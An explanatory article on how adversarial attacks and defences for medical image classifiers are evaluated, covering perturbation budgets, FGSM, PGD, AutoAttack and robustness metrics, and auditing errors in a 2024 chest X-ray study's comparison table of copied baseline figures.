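# Comparing adversarial defences for medical images with published baselines

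## How a defence is tested and what a comparison with a baseline claims

A neural network that classifies medical images takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a diagnosis or a probability for each of several diagnoses. Such a network can do well on ordinary images and still fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. A *defence* is a change to the training, the input processing, the architecture or the screening of inputs that is meant to keep the model right on adversarial examples, or at least detect them. A paper that proposes a new defence usually compares its results with those of earlier ones, the *published baselines*, and concludes that the new defence is better. That conclusion is often hard to check. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen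 and colleagues (2024) found that researchers evaluate different defences in considerably different settings, and said this makes the defences difficult to compare.

### An adversarial X-ray and the size of the change

Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, worked with chest X-rays of children, each 224 by 224 pixels, and with classifiers that sort them into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Take an image that the classifier correctly labels normal. An attacker brightens some pixels a little and darkens others until the label turns to bacterial pneumonia, though a person would notice no difference. Formally, if f is the classifier, x the image and y its right label, then x′ is an adversarial example when

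f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is a measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. Most papers measure distance by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixels together, and ℓ0 counts how many pixels have changed at all. A budget of 0.03 is therefore a different allowance in each norm.

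The meaning of a perturbation budget, ε, also depends on the pixel scale. An 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255. Software commonly rescales these to run from 0 to 1, which makes one grey level 1/255, or about 0.0039. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) used budgets from 2/255, which it calls near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which is clearly visible. Ashraf and colleagues used five budgets from 0.001 to 0.4. If their pixels ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is a quarter of a grey level, which rounding to 8 bits would erase, and the largest is 102 grey levels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, so no model can do better than guess. The same change has a different value on other scales. In a well-known example from *Explaining and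 Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an ε of 0.007 was a single 8-bit step after the network's own conversion of the pixels. A reader therefore has to convert budgets to the same scale before comparing two pipelines.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower it. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction, in one step:

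x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker then clips any pixel that has left the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small step can be enough. The model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the products, and the weights have average size m. Under FGSM, all the small changes push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by εmn. A 224 by 224 X-ray has 50,176 pixels, so if pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by one of the 8-bit grey levels (1/255) shifts the sum by about 197m.

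*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection back into the budget. In the ℓ∞ case, projection moves any pixel more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from many random points around each image, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, which led the team to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

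That was too optimistic for PGD as people run it in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a model is very confident. When they divided the outputs of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, the previously ineffective PGD showed the model's weakness much more accurately.

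Their remedy, *AutoAttack*, combines four attacks and has no parameters for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured a lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10%. The DLR loss divides by the gap between the highest and the third-highest output, so it needs at least three classes, and the targeted version inside AutoAttack needs four. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but a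 medical classifier that separates pneumonia from normal has only two. Anyone who applies AutoAttack to such a classifier must alter or drop a component, so two papers that both report using AutoAttack may have run different tests.

### What the attacker knows

A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. A *black-box* attacker has only the model's outputs, or builds examples on a substitute model in the hope that they will also fool the real one, as many do. *Grey-box* describes anything in between, and its meaning is the least settled of the three. *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis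 and Papakostas, 2021) defines a grey-box attacker as one who knows the model's structure but not its parameters. The term can also describe a quite different attacker, who knows the classifier completely but doesn't know about the defence in front of it.

An *adaptive attack* is designed against the particular defence under test. Suppose the defence is a filter that cleans each X-ray before classification. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the classifier alone, so the filter may remove much of what the attack added. An adaptive attacker follows the gradient through both the filter and the classifier. If the filter has no usable gradient, Carlini and colleagues suggest running it normally in the forward pass and treating it as if it did nothing in the backward pass, since a good filter changes the image very little. They consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of very limited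 use, and they reject the idea that a defender may rely on secrecy.

Adaptive attacks, however, make defences harder to compare. A fixed attack may test one defence severely and another weakly, but attacks tailored to each defence are no longer the same attack. *Attack as Defense* (2021), which proposes a detection method, includes adaptive attacks on that method but not on its baselines, on the grounds that such attacks are usually designed for one specific defence. The reason is understandable, but it means that the new method and the baselines were tested differently.

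### Families of defence

*Adversarial training* trains the model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers, in which δ is the attacker's change to the image and E is the average over the data:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part searches for weights that perform well despite it. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM for the inner part, and their digit classifier's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A baseline labelled "adversarial training" could use either this procedure or a simpler one. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses the simpler one, adding finished adversarial images to the training set and retraining the classifier. The retrained model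 has therefore not been trained on attacks aimed at its new weights.

*Input denoising* is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Ashraf and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Dong and colleagues consider denoising especially risky for medical images, because the part that decides the diagnosis may occupy only a few pixels and may be removed too.

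*Architectural change* alters the network itself, for example by replacing max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, with average pooling.

*Detection* adds a second classifier that separates clean inputs from adversarial ones and leaves the diagnosis unchanged. A detector can separate them perfectly even if every attacked image is misdiagnosed, so its detection rate is not comparable to the accuracy of an adversarially trained model. Evaluating a detector also requires knowing how many clean images it rejects.

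### The measures, computed from one set of counts

In an invented example, a test set has twenty chest X-rays, ten with pneumonia and ten normal. The classifier gives each X-ray a low, middle or high score for pneumonia, and a middle or high score counts as a diagnosis of pneumonia.

| Condition | Pneumonia images scored low / middle / high | Normal images scored low / middle / high | Right answers | AUC |
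|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, no defence | 1 / 1 / 8 | 9 / 1 / 0 | 18 | 0.94 |
| Attacked, no defence | 7 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Unaltered, with defence | 1 / 2 / 7 | 8 / 1 / 1 | 17 | 0.875 |
| Attacked, with defence | 4 / 3 / 3 | 6 / 3 / 1 | 12 | 0.63 |

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered images. Here it is 90% (18 of 20) without the defence and 85% with it, so the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack. *Robust accuracy* is accuracy on the test set under a stated attack and budget, here 30% without the defence and 60% with it. The *accuracy drop* is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, or 60 percentage points for the undefended model and 25 for the defended one. *Accuracy recovery* is the defended model's robust accuracy minus the undefended model's, or 30 points.

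The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. Curl and colleagues count every input, which gives 14 of 20, or 70%, for the bare model and 40% for the defended one. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether to count images that the model already got wrong before the attack. If those images are excluded, and assuming the model still gets them wrong after the attack, the same experiment gives 12 of 18, or 67%, for the bare model and 5 of 17, or 29%, for the defended one.

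*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with a tie counting half. In the last row of the table there are 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs. The pneumonia image scores higher in 45 and ties in 36, so the AUC is (45 + 36/2)/100 = 0.63. Because AUC doesn't use a diagnostic threshold, it can't be converted into accuracy or compared with it directly. For tasks with several labels, researchers must also decide what counts as a successful attack. On such tasks, the attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* aims to make the classifier wrong on every disease the image shows, which is harder than making it wrong on one.

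Drop and recovery are easy to misread. A classifier that labels all twenty images normal has an accuracy of 50% both on clean images and under any attack, so its drop is zero. Recovery depends on the undefended model's accuracy under attack. A defence that raises accuracy from 0% to 50% recovers more than one that raises it from 40% to 60%, though the second defended model is right more often. The drop is also sometimes reported incorrectly. Ashraf and colleagues give an accuracy drop of 67% for one of their networks, VGG16, under PGD, but 67% is the attack success rate. Accuracy fell from 86% on clean images to 33% under that attack, a drop of 53 points.

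When a defence is tested against several attacks, accuracy can be averaged over the attacks or counted image by image, so that an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If the model classifies 12 of the 20 images correctly under PGD and 12 under Square Attack, but only 9 under both, the average is 60%. An attacker who can choose between the two attacks for each image would reduce accuracy to 9 of 20, or 45%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image figure, which also avoids verdicts such as "A is better against one attack, B against the other".

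### What "A beats B" claims

Write R(D, c) for the robust accuracy of defence D under conditions c, where c takes in the data, the task, the underlying model, the preprocessing, the attack and the budget. If papers report different metrics, the metric belongs in c as well. To say that defence A beats baseline B is to say that R(A, c) is greater than R(B, c), with the same c on both sides. What a reader often has instead is R(A, c) from the new paper and R(B, c′) from an old one. The difference between the two figures comes apart as follows:

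R(A, c) − R(B, c′) = [R(A, c) − R(B, c)] + [R(B, c) − R(B, c′)]

Only the bracket that contains both A and B compares the defences themselves. The bracket that contains only B is the change in B's score when B is moved to the new conditions. Suppose A scores 60% in its paper and B scores 50% in another, but B would have scored 65% under A's conditions. A's apparent 10-point lead is then the sum of a 5-point deficit and a 15-point difference due to the change of conditions. Readers cannot work this out from the published figures, which do not include R(B, c), B's score under A's conditions.

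Any difference in test conditions can distort a comparison with a published baseline. Guessing gets 50% on a balanced two-class task but 33% on a balanced three-class one. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, so a larger network may account for part of an advantage that a paper credits to its defence. No correction will make an ℓ∞ result comparable with an ℓ0 result. A paper can at least report the value of c it used. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives, as its model of a complete claim, 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion with ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Others could test that claim, although they would still want to know the dataset and the preprocessing.

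There are two ways to get a figure for B. A *copied baseline* is taken from the earlier paper without running anything, so it was measured under the conditions c′. Ashraf and colleagues, for example, compare their results with figures from seven earlier studies chosen as "in the same modality, task, and method of attack". Even if all seven match on those points, the underlying model, the preprocessing and the budget could still differ. A copied figure can also go out of date. If a defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want new papers to print 80%, because the 99% was wrong.

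A *re-run baseline* is a figure obtained by running the earlier defence again under the new study's conditions, which supplies the missing R(B, c). The RobustBench leaderboard does something similar for natural images. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists more than 120 defended models with their accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy for each. However, the models keep their original training, so they face the same attack but still differ in their networks and training data.

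Re-running B is fair only if the rebuilt version represents it faithfully. A careless reconstruction, or one that nobody has tuned for the new data, will score too low and make A look better than it is. In that case a copied figure may be fairer to B, since it at least comes from the people who knew the defence best. Rebuilding can also be slow: Carlini and colleagues report that in one review of published defences, the reviewers spent five times longer re-implementing the defences than evaluating their security. They therefore ask researchers to release their source code and the exact trained model behind the printed results, because any other model may differ from the one the paper tested.

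## Comparison tables assembled from published figures

Ashraf and colleagues, who put an autoencoder in front of classifiers for children's chest X-rays, took all their baselines from published papers. Their comparison table covers seven earlier studies, with one column for the accuracy drop under attack and another for the accuracy that a defence recovered. Their own results are at the bottom, with drops of up to 55% under FGSM and 67% under PGD, and recoveries of up to 13% and 16% respectively. They conclude that their study outperforms all seven in attack performance and, in defence, three of the four that tested one. The table lists a recovery of 45% for the fourth, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's unqualified claim that the new defence outperforms "state-of-the-art studies".

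The claim about attack performance is odd because FGSM and PGD are the same published methods in every row. A larger drop therefore points to a larger budget, a more fragile classifier, or a classifier that had more accuracy to lose, none of which is a merit of the study. The claim about defence is the one that matters to a reader choosing between methods, and it depends on whether all seven studies classified chest X-rays under FGSM or PGD "in black-box settings", as described in the table.

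### What the earlier studies tested

One of the seven fails the first condition by Ashraf and colleagues' own account. The figures they took from Joel and colleagues (2022), who studied images used in cancer care, are for mammograms. Mammograms are X-ray images, but detecting cancer in a breast is a different task from detecting pneumonia in a child's lungs.

Four other studies do concern chest X-rays, but each set a different problem. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability in Deep Transfer Learning Models to Adversarial Fast Gradient Sign Attack*, separated COVID-19 from normal images using 268 X-rays, and tested no defence. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, classified X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19, and trained a denoiser to clean the images before classification. Tripathi and Mishra (2020), in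 *Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation*, used the same three classes on 1,125 images. Their defence divides the grey scale into overlapping bands and replaces each pixel with the number of the band it fits best, so a small change to a pixel usually leaves its number unchanged. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, drew on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images. They classified images only by whether they showed any of 14 diseases or none, and compared networks with max pooling against the same networks with average pooling.

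| Study | Classes | Classifiers | Budget (ε) | Source of the attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | Normal, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia | VGG16, VGG19, and MobileNetV2 joined to DenseNet169 | 0.001 to 0.4 | Ten stored folders, one for each attack and budget |
| Pal and colleagues | COVID-19, normal | VGG16, Inception-v3 | 0.01 for the copied figure | The classifier under attack |
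| Kansal and colleagues | Normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 | VGG19, COVID-Net | Random, from 0.8 to 8 | VGG19, also when the target was COVID-Net |
| Tripathi and Mishra | Normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 | ResNet-18, VGG-16, GoogLeNet | 0.3 for PGD, 0.008 for FGSM | White-box, by their own description |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Any disease, no finding | Inception-ResNet-v2, NASNet-Large | None fixed | The same network, or the other of the two |

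All five papers report accuracy, but each uses a different collection of images. Two of the tasks have two classes and three have three, so the accuracy expected from guessing also differs. The black-box label fits only two of the four baselines in the table, and it fits those two because Ashraf and colleagues copied the black-box results from each paper and omitted the white-box results.

The budgets differ more than the published numbers suggest. The range of 0.8 to 8 used by Kansal and colleagues makes sense only in grey levels out of 255, while the other numbers appear to refer to pixels scaled from 0 to 1. On that reading, Tripathi and Mishra allowed PGD to change a pixel by up to 76 grey levels and FGSM by up to two. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues set no common budget. Their software searched for the smallest change to each image that made the network err. There is little reason to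 expect an image that has only just crossed one network's decision boundary to fool another, and on the disease images the attacked networks were only 50 to 55% confident in their wrong answers. This may explain why their attacks succeeded completely in the white-box setting but had only a mild effect in the black-box one.

A figure can also be suspect before anyone copies it. On the three-class task, Tripathi and Mishra's undefended ResNet-18 kept 47% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, but only 8% under the basic iterative method (BIM) at 8/255, about a tenth of that budget. Both attacks take the same kind of repeated gradient steps, and any change BIM may make within 8/255 is also open to PGD within 0.3, so a working PGD attack should not have done so much worse. The defended results raise the same doubt. For comparison, Tripathi and Mishra also trained classifiers on images whose grey scale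 they had cut into bands 32 levels wide. A perturbation of 76 levels, the equivalent of ε = 0.3, would push many pixels across two band edges, yet the ResNet-18 version of this defence lost less than half a point under PGD. Ashraf and colleagues limited their table to FGSM and PGD, so they copied the doubtful PGD result and left out BIM, the most damaging of the six attacks in the original.

### How the figures changed in the copying

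Pal and colleagues' VGG16 classified 53 of 54 unaltered test images correctly (98%), but only 4 of 54 (7.41%) under FGSM at ε = 0.01. Accuracy therefore fell by about 91 percentage points. Ashraf and colleagues entered this in their table as a drop of "up to 7.41%" and described it in the text as the lowest reduction in accuracy, although the attack was one of the most damaging in the table.

The same paper gives the correct information elsewhere. An earlier table shows accuracy falling *to* 7.41%, and the literature review puts the fall at up to 90% for VGG16 and 63% for Inception-v3, the same figures as in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2022). A reader who saw only the comparison table could not tell that it contained an error.

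The recoveries credited to Tripathi and Mishra went wrong in a less visible way. The printed drops are right: averaged over the three networks on the three-class task, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 46.1% under PGD, a drop of 41.5 points, and to 38.3% under FGSM, a drop of 49.3. With the defence, accuracy was 86.5% under PGD and 86.4% under FGSM. The recoveries are therefore:

PGD: 86.5 − 46.1 = 40.4

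FGSM: 86.4 − 38.3 = 48.0 (from unrounded averages)

Ashraf and colleagues print 45% for PGD and 37% for FGSM. Neither figure matches anything in the original, but subtracting the *drop* from the defended accuracy gives both to the nearest percent (86.5 − 41.5 = 45.0 and 86.4 − 49.3 = 37.1). The same subtraction gives their figures for the simpler banding defence, 44.5% and 36.5%, so it is very probably what they did. This error reverses the finding, because the defence recovered more against FGSM in the original but recovers more against PGD in the copy. A harsher attack causes a larger drop, so under this formula a defence that ends at the same accuracy scores lower against a stronger attack.

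The copied figures from Kansal and colleagues are accurate, but they cover only half of the paper. In the white-box half, attacks on VGG19 lowered accuracy from 91% to 8%, and the best version of the denoiser raised it to 82%, a recovery of 74 points. In the black-box half, the team tested COVID-Net, a different classifier, on attacked images made for VGG19. Accuracy fell from 87% to 64% under FGSM and to 67% under PGD. Three versions of the denoiser then changed it by 0, −31 and −26 points. The comparison includes only these last three numbers, which make the denoiser appear to have no effect or to lower accuracy.

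Kansal and colleagues had themselves reported that the defence fails in the black-box setting. They explained that they had trained the denoiser to restore VGG19's outputs, so its corrections did not suit COVID-Net. The −31 seems to reflect a complete breakdown. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one class, was 0.50 for normal images and zero for both diseases. A classifier that labels every image normal would get the same scores on three equally common classes. It is fair to count this failure against a defence that has to work with any classifier. But the table compares a denoiser used with the wrong classifier to an autoencoder whose results were not affected by such a mismatch, and it omits the setting in which the denoiser did well.

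The comparison table copies only the black-box results from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, which make their defence look more effective than the white-box results do. The copied accuracy drops, 13 to 27 points depending on the attack, network and pooling, all match the original's black-box results. The recovery of "up to 9%" also matches, and is the difference between 43% accuracy with max pooling and 52% with average pooling on one network under PGD. In the white-box results, FGSM and PGD reduced every network's accuracy to zero whichever pooling it used, so there was no recovery.

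The table below gives the copied numbers next to those that follow from the accuracies in each original. All are percentage points.

| Study and attack | Drop as printed | Drop from the original accuracies | Recovery as printed | Recovery from the original accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, FGSM | 7.41 | 90.7 | none | no defence tested |
| Kansal and colleagues, FGSM | 23 | 23 black-box, 83 white-box | 0, −31, −26 | the same black-box; 0, 74, 68 white-box |
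| Tripathi and Mishra, PGD | 41.5 | 41.5 | 45 | 40.4 |
| Tripathi and Mishra, FGSM | 49.32 | 49.3 | 37 | 48.0 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, PGD | 14 to 27 | 14 to 27 black-box, 70 to 73 white-box | up to 9 | up to 9 black-box, 0 white-box |
| Ashraf and colleagues, PGD | 67 | 56 | 16 | 16 |

Even the correct entries are different kinds of number. Those from Tripathi and Mishra are averages over three networks. A result from Gougeh (2021), who attacked five networks that detect COVID-19, appears as "upto 41.1% avg", which labels one figure as both a maximum and an average. The entry for Joel and colleagues records that "absolute accuracy improves" by 3.7% after adversarial training, without specifying whether the images were attacked or clean. Ashraf and colleagues' own entries are the best of fifteen results for each attack (three classifiers at five budgets), a choice that would make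 any method look better. Averaged in the same way as Tripathi and Mishra's figures, Ashraf and colleagues' recoveries are about 12 points for PGD and 7 for FGSM, compared with the 16 and 13 in the table.

### The study's own row

The 67% in the last row is an attack success rate that Ashraf and colleagues mistook for the drop in accuracy, which was actually 53 points. They repeated this mistake from their results in the comparison table, the conclusion and the abstract. Their largest real drop under PGD is 56 points, at ε = 0.4. The same set of results also contains the opposite mistake, listing one classifier's drop (48.6) as its attack success rate, which should be 66%. In the results with the autoencoder, an improvement from 31% to 46% is listed as 5% instead of 15%.

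With the correct number, the claim to have the largest drops no longer holds, even within the table. The closest baseline is *Susceptibility of paediatric pneumonia detection model under projected gradient descent adversarial attacks* (Siddiqi, Ahraf and Kandhro, 2023), which shares two authors with the new study and attacks the same kind of classifier for the same disease. Ashraf and colleagues list its drop as 62.82 points and its lowest accuracy as 33.33%, so it must have started at about 96%. Their own VGG16 started at 86% and fell to 30%. The two classifiers ended with similar accuracy, and the older study has the larger drop because its classifier was more accurate before the attack.

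A more serious problem is that accuracy under attack in the new study bears no relation to the strength of the attack. The largest attack budget is 400 times the smallest, yet all thirty results, from three classifiers, two attacks and five budgets, lie between 28% and 38%. Their average is 33.5%, and guessing among three equally common classes would give 33.3%. If each result rests on the 300 attacked test images made for that budget, chance alone would produce about this spread.

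Pal and colleagues found, as expected, that accuracy fell as the FGSM attack got stronger. Their VGG16 classified 51 of 54 images correctly at ε = 0.001, 40 at 0.003, 16 at 0.005 and 4 at 0.01. Their task and images were different, so the exact numbers need not carry over, but a stronger attack should do more damage somewhere along the range. A successful white-box attack can also push accuracy well below chance, because it moves each image towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 8% for Kansal and colleagues and to zero for Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues.

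The results at the smallest budget, ε = 0.001, are the hardest to explain. This budget is about a quarter of a grey level, so rounding to 8 bits would erase the attack's changes. Ashraf and colleagues kept their attacked images in folders. If those were ordinary 8-bit files, the images for ε = 0.001 were identical to the original X-rays, and the classifiers should have scored about 83 to 86% on them, as they did before the attack, but they scored 28 to 38%. There is also only one folder for each attack and budget, though there are three classifiers. If all three shared the folders, at least two were tested on images made for another network, which makes such a large drop at this budget even less likely.

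Another set of the paper's results allows a check that needs no assumption about files. Alongside accuracy, Ashraf and colleagues report recall, the share of images in a class that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the three classes with each class weighted by its size. That average is always equal to accuracy. If class k has nₖ images, of which the classifier gets cₖ right, and N is the total, then

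weighted recall = Σ (nₖ/N) · (cₖ/nₖ) = Σ cₖ/N = accuracy

The printed accuracy and recall agree in all thirty attacked conditions but not on the clean images, where the accuracies are 84%, 86% and 82.6% and the recalls are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.35. The two sets of clean figures cannot both describe the same predictions on the same images. According to the recalls, the classifiers performed at about chance level on unaltered X-rays too.

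One possible explanation is that a fault in the evaluation pipeline mismatched the images and their labels. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and the paper does not mention such a fault. It can easily happen if a program shuffles the images before passing them to the classifier, then compares the answers with a list of labels still in the original order. The resulting accuracy has nothing to do with the attack. The clean test set has 234 normal images, 242 with bacterial pneumonia and 140 with viral pneumonia, so scrambled labels would give an accuracy of about 35% if the classifier's answers followed roughly the same proportions. The three clean recalls lie on either side of that figure. Precision, the share of a classifier's answers for a class that are right, is also consistent with this explanation. A classifier that gave every attacked image the same label would have a weighted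 precision of about 0.11, but the printed values run from 0.27 to 0.39, so the answers were spread over the classes but unrelated to the true labels.

Scrambled labels do not fully explain the results, because a fault in every run would have kept accuracy near 33%, the level of guessing, and the thirty accuracies with the autoencoder average 43%. The fault may not have affected some or all of the defended runs. Alternatively, the classifiers may have received the stored images on the wrong pixel scale, and the autoencoder may have partly corrected this because its last layer forces every pixel between 0 and 1. Checking the saved predictions would settle the question. If either explanation is right, the 16-point recovery has little to do with removing adversarial perturbations.

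The autoencoder's design gives some independent reason for doubt. Ashraf and colleagues trained it to reproduce 3,000 clean X-rays, so it never had an adversarial example to correct. Its narrowest layer holds 56 × 56 × 32 = 100,352 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels, so it expands the image, although denoising is supposed to rely on compression. The mean squared error on validation images was 0.0173. Its square root is 0.13, or about 34 grey levels, so the autoencoder typically altered a pixel by more than the attack could at four of the five budgets. The effect on clean X-rays is important, but the defended results begin at ε = 0.001 and include no unaltered images. The best accuracy with the defence, under any attack, was 49%.

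### A ranking that reverses

A ranking by accuracy recovery can favour the less accurate defence, even when every number is copied correctly. In an invented example, one team reports on defence A and another on defence B, each using a two-class task with 100 test images.

| | Right without attack or defence | Right under attack, no defence | Right under attack, with defence | Accuracy recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
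| Defence A, first paper | 92 | 12 | 62 | 50 points |
| Defence B, second paper | 90 | 48 | 74 | 26 points |

By recovery, A is almost twice as good as B. By robust accuracy, B wins, since it leaves the classifier right on 12 more images. The general condition is simple. Let U be the accuracy under attack without the defence and R the accuracy with it, so that recovery is R − U. Defence A wins on recovery and loses on robust accuracy whenever

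0 < R(B) − R(A) < U(B) − U(A)

Here the two differences are 12 and 36. If both defences had protected the same classifier against the same attack on the same images, U would have been the same for both, the right-hand side would have been zero, and the two rankings could not have differed. The reversal is therefore evidence that the two papers' test conditions differed.

Robust accuracy does not make the two defences comparable. Under attack, the first team's undefended classifier still classified 12 images correctly, and the second team's classified 48. The second team may have used a weaker attack, in which case B's 74 came from an easier test on which A might have reached 80. Or the second team's classifier may have been more robust before any defence was added. Neither column shows which explanation is correct.

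The published figures also rank defences differently by accuracy recovered and by final accuracy. Kansal and colleagues recovered 74 points in the white-box setting, compared with 48 points for Tripathi and Mishra against FGSM, but their final accuracy was lower, at 82% compared with 86%. In Ashraf and colleagues' table, their own autoencoder recovered 16 points and average pooling recovered 9, but the autoencoder's final accuracy in that case was 46 or 47%, compared with 52% for average pooling. Average pooling's result is from a two-class task, where 52% is barely better than guessing, and the autoencoder's is from a three-class task, where 46% is somewhat better, so it would be rash to prefer either.

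One version of Kansal and colleagues' denoiser recovered no accuracy in the black-box test. Accuracy was already 64% without it, because COVID-Net had partly resisted the transferred attack, and it stayed at 64% with it. The autoencoder's best result was 49% on a task with the same number of classes. Ranking the two by robust accuracy would therefore place a denoiser that made no difference above the autoencoder that supposedly beats it.

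A comparison table would be much safer if it included the four accuracies behind these measures, which are accuracy with and without the attack, each measured with and without the defence. A reader can use them to calculate the drop and the recovery, see how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean images, and notice a weak attack or a poor classifier. Listing all four would also have exposed the error about Pal and colleagues, in which a fall from 98% to 7% was recorded as a drop of 7.

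### Copied figures in newer work

Researchers were still repeating figures without their experimental conditions in 2026. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites evidence that perturbations of ε = 0.004 can reduce accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI. It correctly presents these figures as the accuracy remaining after the attack, but does not name the attack, the norm, the classifiers, the number of classes or the clean accuracies. MRI classifiers may be the most fragile of the three, but the lower figure could also reflect a weaker network or a task with more classes, where accuracy has more room to fall. If someone entered the three figures as drops in accuracy, as happened with Pal and colleagues' result, MRI would appear to be the most robust.

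Verbal descriptions of an attack are no safer to copy. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN Based Medical Diagnostics* (2026) proposes a defence for X-ray diagnosis that combines a neural network with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees. It calls PGD at ε = 0.006 a strong attack. In Ashraf and colleagues' experiments, 0.006 is the second smallest of five budgets, and Tripathi and Mishra use a PGD budget of 0.3, which is fifty times as large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.006 can change a pixel by about one and a half grey levels. That can be enough to fool an undefended classifier, as Pal and colleagues' VGG16 lost most of its accuracy between 0.003 and 0.007. But a later table with a column headed "accuracy under strong PGD" could put a result at 0.006 next to one at 0.3, even though every entry was faithful to its source.

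### Why researchers copy

Copying published figures takes little work, and re-running the baselines is often impractical. To repeat the work of Tripathi and Mishra alone, a team would have to train nine classifiers for each of two X-ray tasks and nine more for CT, each five times for cross-validation. That makes 135 training runs for a single baseline, before any attack. A team with seven baselines and one modest computer will not do this, and some of the code, trained models or patient images may no longer be available. If journals accepted only re-run baselines, small groups would probably compare their defences with fewer earlier ones, or only with those that are easy to run.

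A better argument than cost for copying published figures is that a defence's designers know best how to tune it, and a rival may rebuild it badly. But this argument supports copying the figure that shows the defence in its intended use. For Kansal and colleagues' denoiser, that figure is the 74 points recovered with the classifier it was trained for, accompanied by a note that it failed with another classifier.

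The designers also tuned the defence for their own problem. Settings chosen to protect a three-class COVID-19 classifier may be poor for one that detects pneumonia in children, so the copied figure measures only how well the defence worked on the original problem. Copying the figure avoids the risk of rebuilding the defence badly, but does nothing to reduce the difference between the old conditions, c′, and the new ones, c.

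The difference vanishes only when the two papers share the same test images, classifier, attack and budget. Then c′ equals c, and a copied number is as good as a re-run one, or better than a careless one. Researchers who work on a common benchmark can come close to this. No two of the studies by Ashraf et al., Pal et al., Kansal et al., Asgari Taghanaki et al., and Tripathi and Mishra used the same images and budget, so none could serve as a direct baseline for another.

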